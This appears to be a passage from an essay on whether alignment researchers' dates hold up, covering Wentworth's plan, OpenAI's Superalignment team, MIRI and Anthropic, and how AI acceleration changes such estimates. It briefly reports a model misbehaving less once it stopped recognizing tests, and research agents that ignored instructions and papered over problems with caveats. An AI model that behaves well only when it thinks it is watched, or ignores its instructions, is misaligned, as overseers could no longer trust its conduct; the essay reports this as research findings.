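Alignment researchers could test whether corrections make their own estimates more accurate. Each group would record its uncorrected estimate, apply a correction fixed in advance, and later measure how far off both estimates were. It would also have to count unfinished projects, since leaving them out would favour the shorter estimates. Groups could get results within a year or two for small empirical projects, such as testing whether a training method changes a model's behaviour. A correction that worked on those might still fail on theoretical work, where one missing idea can delay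 the whole project.

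## What became of alignment researchers' own dates

A few alignment researchers and companies have published dates for their own work, and some of those dates have now passed. Wentworth's plan has the fullest record, because he reported on it every year from 2021 to 2025.

### Wentworth's plan, year by year

The main steps in Wentworth's 2021 plan were to clear up basic confusions about agency, such as how to tell whether a trained network contains something with goals of its own, and then to build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave himself better than even odds of finishing before AGI, which he expected in 10 to 15 years. He thought the field would have a workable paradigm, his word for its questions and tools, in about five years.

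Much of the plan depended on understanding abstraction. Wentworth thinks that very different minds in the same world will tend to form many of the same concepts, which he calls natural abstractions. One of his examples is a box of gas, where the molecules collide so chaotically that an observer who is even slightly uncertain about their motion soon can't know anything about them except a few quantities, such as their number and total energy. Any mind, human or AI, that wants to predict the gas has to use those quantities.

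If researchers could extract such concepts automatically from any system, they could check whether a network has a concept of a tree or of human values. In *The Plan*, Wentworth compared this to introducing the thermometer to the study of heat. He hoped to have efficient algorithms to demonstrate by mid-2022, and then to let engineers apply them to AI models while he worked on other things.

By the end of 2022 he still didn't have the algorithms. He and Jeffery Andrade had each tried and failed to find natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, but a smaller experiment with an image-generating network went well. Theoretical work had gone faster than he expected and practical work slightly slower. He noted that this pattern can mean a theory is becoming detached from reality, but thought the difference too small to worry about much. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*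 he still judged that he was on schedule for his eight-year estimate, which included three years for theory. He also gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would focus mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

By *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), the second step of the plan had changed. Researchers would now look through an AI's own concepts for a suitable goal and then redirect the AI toward it. By the end of 2023, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had also developed natural latents, a version of the theory that still works when its conditions hold only approximately.

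They then spent three to four months trying to turn the theory into a product, an image editor that would let people change a picture through the concepts inside an image-generating network, for example by moving one person's head. They took the quickest route at every step, knowing it would probably fail but expecting to learn from the failure. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), it did fail and taught them very little, and both men came to see it as a major mistake. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

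In the 2024 update, Wentworth also lowered his odds of a good outcome to definitely below 50%. He had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a paradigm and speed up. He and Lorell had estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. He thought such a gain was very plausible because, by his account, working with Lorell had roughly tripled his own output.

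A year later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth called natural latents a major foothold but described the search for the next one as "wide open". Natural latents show which information a high-level description has to contain, but not how best to represent it or how to find the laws that connect the quantities, such as the law relating a gas's pressure to its temperature. He and Lorell understood even less about how a network comes to store such patterns. The post gives no completion date or odds.

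No update for 2026 seems to have appeared by early December, but the work has continued. *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026) reports that Duleba, who previously worked on communications at MIRI, has worked full time on natural abstractions with Wentworth since January. She had spent the year so far mostly studying. A few hours of Wentworth's explanations give her about a week of material, and she plans to write up much of what he knows because he had never properly done so. So a new colleague can take a long time to speed up this kind of research.

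### The milestones against both estimates

Comparing these results with Wentworth's two estimates takes some inference, because his outside view was a probability rather than a duration.

His "10 to 15 years" can be read as an outside-view estimate of how long alignment research would take, but he may never have meant it as one. In 2021 it was his median for the arrival of AI. In the 2022 update he wrote that the plan had been optimistic about solving alignment in the next 10 to 15 years, or 9 to 14 by then, which sounds like an estimate for the research. But the same post begins by repeating that 10 to 15 years was his AI timeline, so he probably meant solving alignment in the time available.

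On either reading, the outside view implies a median of no more than about 10 to 15 years for the plan, because a project with an even chance of beating AGI should have roughly the same median as AGI. That is 1.25 to 1.9 times the inside-view estimate of eight years. The table's third column multiplies each milestone's time from the end of 2021 by this factor, so all its dates are inferences. Treating the dates for the algorithms and the paradigm as inside-view estimates is also an inference. Wentworth described the algorithms date as what he expected or hoped, and based the paradigm date on the current rate of progress and a gut feeling.

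| Milestone | Inside-view date | Outside-view date (inferred) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for extracting abstractions | Mid-2022 | Second half of 2022 | Missed both |
| Core theory | End of 2024 | Late 2025 to mid-2027 | Missed the first; apparently still unfinished at the end of 2025 |
| A workable paradigm | End of 2026 | 2028 to 2031 | He had largely given up on a field-wide one by the end of 2024 |
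| The whole plan | End of 2029 | 2031 to 2036 | Not yet due |

If the theory was unfinished at the end of 2025, the overrun ratio for that stage was at least 1.3, and it will be at least 1.7 if the theory is still unfinished at the end of 2026. Wentworth expected theory and practice to overlap, so some leftover theory after three years wouldn't have meant a delay. But an open-ended search for the next major piece looks more like a delay.

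The outside view has therefore done better than the inside view on the theory, though any later date would have done so. It did no better on the algorithms. The field also seems not to have converged, but Wentworth had given convergence only a 40% chance, so this doesn't count against his judgment.

The productivity estimate from 2024 implies a much longer delay. At the end of that year, five of the eight years were left. If being on track meant finishing in those five years, the remaining work would take 15 to 20 years at the existing pace. The total would then be 18 to 23 years, and the overrun ratio between 2.3 and 2.9. If it meant finishing before AGI, which Wentworth then thought was most likely about ten years away, the remaining work would take 30 to 40 years, and the ratio would be over 4. One reader of the 2025 update took him to mean the second. Wentworth made neither forecast,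 since he hoped to speed up.

The deadline may have moved closer too. At the end of 2024, Wentworth's best guess was that AI that can improve itself without help was about ten years away, and that people were too excited about reasoning models, which work through a problem in words before answering. If he was wrong about reasoning models, he expected self-improving AI in two to three years.

The shorter date now looks closer to the truth. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that reasoning models were carrying out research projects, and that he strongly expected progress to continue at this speed until AI was improving itself. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, so he has seen results that outsiders haven't.

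Wentworth planned to switch to his makeshift scheme once AGI was about 18 to 24 months away. If AGI arrives on the shorter schedule, the time to switch has already passed. In the 2025 update, he still planned to work mainly on foundations until very late. He has not reported building the scheme, so his clearest correction of a gut estimate, from under 12 months to 18–24, remains untested.

### Why the plan fell behind

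The failed image editor accounts for very little of the delay, since three or four months is about 4% of eight years. Wentworth also doesn't think he misjudged how hard it would be to get the theory working in practice. When a reader of the 2024 update asked him about this, he answered that the difficulty had been "pretty on-par" with his expectations.

Wentworth came to expect less help. In 2021 he assumed that engineers would take up his algorithms and that a shared paradigm would bring in much of the field. By 2024 he and Lorell planned to do more of the work themselves and rely on a narrower set of people. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a directory entry for this line of research, puts its total staff at one to ten full-time people. Wentworth also wrote in 2024 that the results so far were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person. If he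 is right, the two of them worked faster than he once expected but still fell behind because the plan needed more people.

A planner could have caught this mistake by listing the help she expected from people she didn't employ and estimating how long the work would take without that help. Studying the research more closely would not have revealed it.

One commenter on the 2025 update wrote that Wentworth didn't seem to be making much progress relative to how close he had said he was. The commenter thought Wentworth jumps from a few examples to a general theory, when he should study many particular concepts and generalize gradually. To the commenter, natural latents seemed to lump together things as different as one particular tree and the category of trees. The commenter admitted they hadn't followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024.

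Another commenter doubted that a compact theory of concepts exists, and compared the search for one to a search for the formula for a strong economy. This commenter guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell, and that most of the work remained. After the first commenter objected, the second conceded that the number might be closer to 1,000, and added that Wentworth was very likely among the ten people with the best public understanding of alignment.

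These numbers are only impressions, but they imply very different errors in the three-year estimate. If a few central ideas explain abstraction, natural latents could be a large share of the theory, and the estimate was only somewhat too short. If understanding concepts takes thousands of separate ideas, the estimate left out nearly all the steps, and multiplying it by an ordinary overrun ratio would not correct it.

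The first commenter also objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a mind built like a human one. If so, an AI might have no natural concept for what people value, and researchers could then finish the theory and still have no goal to redirect the AI toward. This objection concerns the chance of success more than the date.

### OpenAI's four years

OpenAI set itself a clearer deadline in July 2023, when it gave itself four years, until July 2027, to work out how to align superintelligence. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and said that success was not guaranteed, so the date was more a target than a forecast. The company assigned the work mainly to a new team, Superalignment, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

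The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other teams. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised computing power. His half-dozen anonymous sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

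The promise was also hard to check. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI would count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, nobody could have shown before the fourth year that OpenAI had broken its promise. Researchers whose plan depends on a sponsor should ask for a delivery schedule, because a four-year total can leave them with almost nothing for three years.

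A forecaster estimating the chance that a company's alignment programme finishes on time should count the dissolved team as a failure, like the abandoned surgical trials. If she is estimating how long the research takes with steady support, the case shows only that the team hadn't finished after ten months, about a fifth of the planned time. With that support, the team might have met its July 2027 date or taken decades longer, so the case doesn't show that the research forecast was wrong.

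Leike's next team, at Anthropic, provides better evidence of slow research. In *Alignment is not solved* he writes that it spent a good part of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where it is difficult to say what a good answer is, and hadn't made much progress. The work was part of its research on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they can't reliably judge alone, and which OpenAI's 2023 plan had listed in its first step. Leike's best guess was that the tasks his team could grade don't benefit from the extra reasoning that its methods encourage. He didn't blame a lack of computing power. He was still more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, because simple changes to training had worked so well on current models.

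OpenAI has continued to work on the problem without the Superalignment team. Ten months before the deadline, Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of advances long in development. But he believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He also thought that there was no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and that researchers were unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

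Forecasters on Metaculus don't expect the company to announce success in time. Their median was 1% in September 2025, and the site still showed 1% in June 2026, with 218 people taking part. Since the question is about an announcement, the figure may be low partly because the company lost the team that would have made it.

A related forecast has changed more. Between the same two dates, the estimated share of alignment experts who will consider alignment techniques sufficient in 2029 fell from about 41% to 20%. Fewer than 40 people had forecast on that question, so a few of them could have shifted the estimate substantially. It fell even though Leike was reporting better-behaved models at the time, perhaps because the forecasters expected the harder problem of superintelligence to arrive sooner.

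### MIRI's research push

MIRI never gave its main research programme a public completion date. In 2017 it began a set of ambitious new research directions and kept most of them private. At the end of 2020 it announced that the effort had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the institute's main focus.

Unlike Superalignment, this work ended because MIRI's leaders judged the results too poor and withdrew the resources themselves. A forecaster can therefore count it as a research failure, but can't calculate an overrun ratio without a predicted duration. Because so much of the work was private, outsiders have little way to tell whether the ideas were wrong or the researchers stopped too early. MIRI still does some technical research, according to Duleba, but now spends most of its effort on communications and policy.

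In 2021, MIRI was the obvious reference class for Wentworth's work, since it had studied the theory of agency for years. In *The Plan*, he asked why he expected to go so much faster than MIRI, and answered that it had been asking slightly the wrong questions. For example, its researchers had studied self-copying agents by asking how one system of proofs could trust its successor. Wentworth would have treated the problem as a simple model of evolution, which researchers could check against real organisms.

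That is a specific reason to expect better results, and he may have been right about the questions. But better questions wouldn't protect him from a shortage of collaborators, or from finding that the theory needed several more major ideas. He could have lowered his odds somewhat because of MIRI's record, then raised them part of the way back because his approach was different. His outside view may already have included such an adjustment, but he didn't describe one.

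### Anthropic's goal for interpretability

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company aimed by 2027 to have interpretability methods that could reliably detect most problems in a model. This goal is much narrower than solving alignment. The date could mean the beginning of 2027, which is less than a month away, or some point during that year.

Leike's account from January 2026 suggests that Anthropic was still some way from its goal of detecting most model problems. Its best overall measure of alignment was still an automated audit of a model's behaviour, and methods for examining the model's internals had a supporting role. Leike's colleagues used these methods to estimate how far a model's good behaviour depended on recognizing that it was being tested. After they removed a set of training data that encouraged this recognition in Claude Opus 4.5, the model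 recognized tests less often and misbehaved less. This result was useful, but it concerned only one kind of problem.

Experts also disagree about how far the field has to go. In the discussion of the 2024 update, Wentworth argued that interpretability researchers mostly study structures inside networks and still can't say how those structures relate to things in the world. A reader replied that determining whether an AI would kill people was "way too advanced" for the field at that stage, and that researchers were still working out the basics of how parts of a network combine. Nearly two years later, Pachocki wrote that researchers could learn about small mechanisms inside a model, much as neuroscientists do with brains, but still couldn't fully describe the model's overall behaviour.

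Judging whether the goal was met will be difficult even after the date has passed, because nobody can say that a method detects most problems without knowing how many there were. Researchers can control the number by training flaws into a model on purpose and asking another team to find them, and OpenAI's 2023 plan proposed tests of this kind. A method that finds nine planted flaws out of ten might do much worse on flaws that arise by accident, which may be subtler or of a kind nobody thought to plant.

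### How much these cases can show

None of the final deadlines has passed. Wentworth's inside-view date is in 2029, OpenAI's is in July 2027, and Anthropic's is sometime in 2027. Until more projects finish or reach their dates, nobody can calculate a typical overrun ratio for alignment research. The record so far consists of a few missed milestones, one dissolved team and one programme that its leaders gave up.

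So few misses are weak evidence of how often alignment researchers will meet their dates. If three independent projects each had a 63% chance of finishing on time, all three would be late about one time in twenty. Wentworth's missed milestones are even weaker evidence because they belong to one plan, so a gap in the theory of abstraction can delay the algorithms, the paradigm and the final result together.

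The researchers also grade their own work, and their standards can change, so they can describe similar results first as a success and later as a failure. In 2022 Wentworth reported that an experiment on an image-generating network had worked quite well, and in 2024 he reported that the image editor had not worked very well. When a reader asked about the difference, he explained that the two had succeeded to about the same degree, but that he and Lorell had set the bar much higher the second time. In the earlier experiment, which used a small network, he had been satisfied to move anything in the picture in any natural way.

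A related weakness of the eight-year estimate is that Wentworth disclosed it a year after making it, in the post where he said he was on schedule. There is no reason to doubt his memory, but researchers who are behind their private estimates may be less likely to mention them. If so, the public estimates will look more accurate than the rest. A log of dated forecasts, published or left with someone else from the start, would avoid this.

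A goal like solving alignment is even harder to grade when experts disagree about how much work is left. Transformer reported in 2026 that Garriga-Alonso had left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress. Leike and Pachocki both think the main problem is still open. If all four graded OpenAI's goal next July, they might well disagree about the same models.

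The cases are more informative about what can go wrong. Wentworth expected help that didn't come, OpenAI's team never received the computing power it had been promised, and MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their own approach. The first two problems have little to do with how hard alignment is, so before starting, a team can find out who has agreed to help and when its computing power will arrive. For the third, it can decide in advance what result would make it stop, and by what date.

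## How AI doing the research changes the estimate

Nearly all the overrun ratios and base rates available to planners come from research that people did with little or no help from AI. But AI's role in research is growing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday worked by the company's research staff.

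If AI makes research faster, moving an estimate toward how long past projects took can make it worse. The team in the worked example expects its project to take 8 years, while similar projects took a median of 25. If the project will really take 7 years with AI's help, the five-step correction raises the estimate to 14 and increases the error from one year to seven. This happens because the 25-year median comes from projects done without AI. If the team knew that AI had halved the usual duration, it would use 12.5 years instead and get a corrected estimate of 10, but it is hard to find out how much faster the work has become.

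### Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow

The writer Benjamin Todd made a mistake of this kind when he forecast AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a score he had not expected until around 2030.

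Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell about halfway between the older trend and the faster one, roughly as the five-step procedure recommends when *r* is 0.5. Progress stayed on the faster trend. By the end of 2025 he had stopped hedging this way, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

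Most other people also expected progress to be slower than it was. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, missed by the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule was to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months, an overrun ratio of between 1 and 3.

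Todd chose which forecasts to score after he knew the results. A 2022 forecasting tournament provides cleaner evidence, because its organizers fixed the questions in advance. They asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity and related technologies, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

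All four tests depended on the same improvement in AI models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50. An analysis of Metaculus forecasts for Open Philanthropy found a similar split within AI, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and publications. Because forecasters err in both directions, it would be a mistake to shorten every technology forecast by a standard amount.

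Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple extension of the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend either. When the pace of a field may have changed, the recent trend is probably a better starting point than a long-run average, though it can miss in either direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures, in which case a straight-line forecast would have underestimated progress. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks implied.

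This is consistent with the planning fallacy, which concerns people's predictions about their own tasks. The superforecasters weren't building AI, so they had no plan of their own to be optimistic about. Similarly, the observers in Buehler's tutorial experiment overestimated how long other people would take. The company leaders were predicting their own organizations' work, and their dates were too early, as we would expect from the planning fallacy, though they also had an incentive to impress investors.

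An alignment researcher can make both mistakes at once, by expecting her own work to go too quickly and AI to advance too slowly. Wentworth may have done so. At the end of 2024 his research was taking longer than he had planned, and he thought self-improving AI was probably about ten years away. Both errors make a researcher think she has more time to spare than she does, so they add up.

### Proofs that arrived early

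In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem in mathematics as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey rather than about thirty.

Two more famous problems were solved in November. Mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The other problem was VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP that dates from the late 1970s. Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

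At the end of 2024, the *n*/(*t* + *n*) rule would have given the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 165 years, a 1.2% chance of being proved within two years and an even chance by about 2190. It would have given VP ≠ VNP, which had been open for about 45 years, about a 4% chance within two years and an even chance by about 2070.

People talk about these two cases because somebody solved them, so they don't refute the rule by themselves. The rule implies that a few out of a hundred famous problems would be solved in any two years. The total number of solutions is stronger evidence against it. Todd writes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. At 1% a year, the rate that fitted Hisano and Sornette's record of conjectures, 200 solutions in a year would require a pool of 20,000 such problems.

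The rule fails here because its only input is the problem's age. Counting effort instead of years would have helped. If AI does as much work on a problem in one year as people had done in all the years before, the effort version of the rule gives a 50% chance of a solution in that year, however old the problem is. But to use that version in 2024, a forecaster would have needed to know how much useful work AI was about to do.

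### Whether alignment resembles a proof

A proof checker can verify a finished proof without human judgment, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and discard the wrong ones with little effort. Its developers can also train it on the results. No comparable program can check whether a training method will still work on a superintelligence.

Some alignment work is fairly easy to check, such as the behaviour audits on which Leike's team made quick progress. The team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, which are not easy to check.

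*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a direct test of AI on research that is hard to check. A team based at Princeton gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and when their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats.

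Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the agents' failures are the kind that would matter most in alignment theory, where researchers need to notice that an approach isn't working and find another.

The agents also managed their time badly. Both stopped with hours left and less than half of their budget spent, and they ignored instructions about how long to spend exploring. They weren't asked to predict how long their work would take, but their poor time management is a reason to be careful about accepting an agent's own schedule for a research project.

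Theoretical alignment research falls between the two extremes. AI might prove a theorem about Wentworth's natural latents, and Lean could confirm the proof, but not that the theorem's assumptions hold for real neural networks or that the theorem matters for controlling them. The early proofs are therefore a good reason to shorten the estimate for proving well-defined theorems, but a much weaker reason to shorten it for deciding which theorems to prove. OpenAI, which hopes to use automated researchers on alignment, says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace with AI's other abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts share this worry.

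### How much time AI really saves

A research group could measure the effect of AI by asking its members how much time they save, but people judge this badly. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers (abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). They completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

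The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. On a task that takes ten hours without AI, the programmers would expect to take 7.6 hours with it, take 11.9, and afterwards believe they had taken 8. Their overrun ratio would be nearly 1.6 even if their ten-hour estimate were exactly right.

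Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is no longer good evidence on whether AI slows programmers down. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI. The other 47 seemed about 4% faster, which could be chance. But METR considers the results unreliable, because many programmers refused to take part if it meant doing some tasks without AI. Those who refused may well be the ones who gain the most from AI, so the true speed-up is probably larger.

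People still think AI helps them much more than has been measured. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's trial, which was running in March 2025, measured a slowdown, but it involved different people, and value isn't the same as speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

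Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up one activity can overstate its effect on a whole project. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At Anthropic, staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the eightfold increase still implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if each line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

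The best evidence for an entire company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

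That is much less than the staff believed but more than many outsiders had expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

METR's estimate is still a poor guide to alignment research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. An alignment group would learn more from its own work. For a month or two, it could randomly choose which of its smaller tasks to do with AI and log the hours spent on tasks with and without it, as METR did.

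### A formula for partial acceleration

AI will probably speed up some parts of a project far more than others. If a share *s* of the project's duration becomes *k* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the new duration, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

If 70% of the work runs ten times faster, *s* is 0.7 and *k* is 10, so the project takes 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37 times as long. The corrected estimate falls from 14 years to 5.2. The next table shows the results for other values of *s* and *k*.

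| Share accelerated (*s*) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11.9 years | 10.2 years | 9.8 years |
| 0.5 | 10.5 years | 7.7 years | 7.0 years |
| 0.7 | 9.1 years | 5.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 0.9 | 7.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.4 years |

Once AI does its share of the work ten times faster, further speedup saves little time. With *s* at 0.7, making that share instant saves only one more year, while raising *s* to 0.9 saves two and a half. The parts that AI can't speed up made up 30% of the original 14 years, but they make up 81% of the remaining 5.2. A reader of Kwa's note made the same point about programming. If half of a researcher's job isn't coding, and that half can't go any faster, even instant coding can only double her output.

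The share *s* must be measured in calendar time along the longest chain of dependent steps. In Soares's toy model, even if AI did the divisible 90% of the work overnight, the project would still take 25 years. A group that counts staff hours might set *s* at 0.9, when the correct value for predicting the finish date is zero.

An AI system's success rate is also easy to mistake for *s*. The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded without help on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

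Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, and she needs half an hour to check the agent's work. If she has to do the task from scratch whenever the agent fails, her average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, which is only 29% less than without the agent. If checking takes longer than about 1.4 hours (46% of three), she would be faster without the agent. This is a serious limitation for alignment, where checking an answer can be almost as hard as finding it. The calculation also assumes that she notices every failure.

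A planner should first estimate how long the work would take without AI, correct that estimate using the record of past projects, and then apply the formula. The 14-year figure combines the team's 8 years with a record of projects done by people. If the team had already assumed that AI would write its code, the formula would count that help twice.

AI may also make AGI arrive sooner. In the worked example, the team had about a 19% chance of finding a solution within ten years. Suppose AGI was ten years away, but AI progress doubles in speed and cuts that to five. If half of the alignment work runs ten times faster, the median duration falls from 14 years to under eight, but the chance of finishing before AGI also falls, to about 16%. If 70% of the work runs ten times faster, the chance rises to about 28%. The chance stays at about 19% if AI speeds up about 56% of the work tenfold, because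 the project's duration and the time available then both halve. These figures assume that the chance of the project never succeeding stays at 40%, although AI might change that too.

### OpenAI's dates for an automated researcher

If AI will do most of the research, the estimate also depends on when it will be able to. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028.

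On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal on time. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This fits the definition, but it means researchers still had to supervise the work.

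The date is only modest evidence for the company's forecasts, because OpenAI both made the forecast and judged it, and "intern-level" is open to wide interpretation. The forecast also looked only eleven months ahead, and the company was already building such systems. The 2028 goal is more demanding, because an independent researcher has to choose problems and recognize dead ends, which the agents in the Princeton test did badly. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward that goal.

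Suppose an alignment project that would take 14 years without AI starts in December 2026, and in March 2028 an automated researcher makes 70% of the remaining work ten times faster. The project then takes about six years. It takes 7.3 years if the automated researcher arrives two years late, and 10.6 years if it arrives on time but can speed up only 30% of the remaining work. Within these ranges, the estimate depends more on how much of alignment research the automated researcher can do than on when it arrives.
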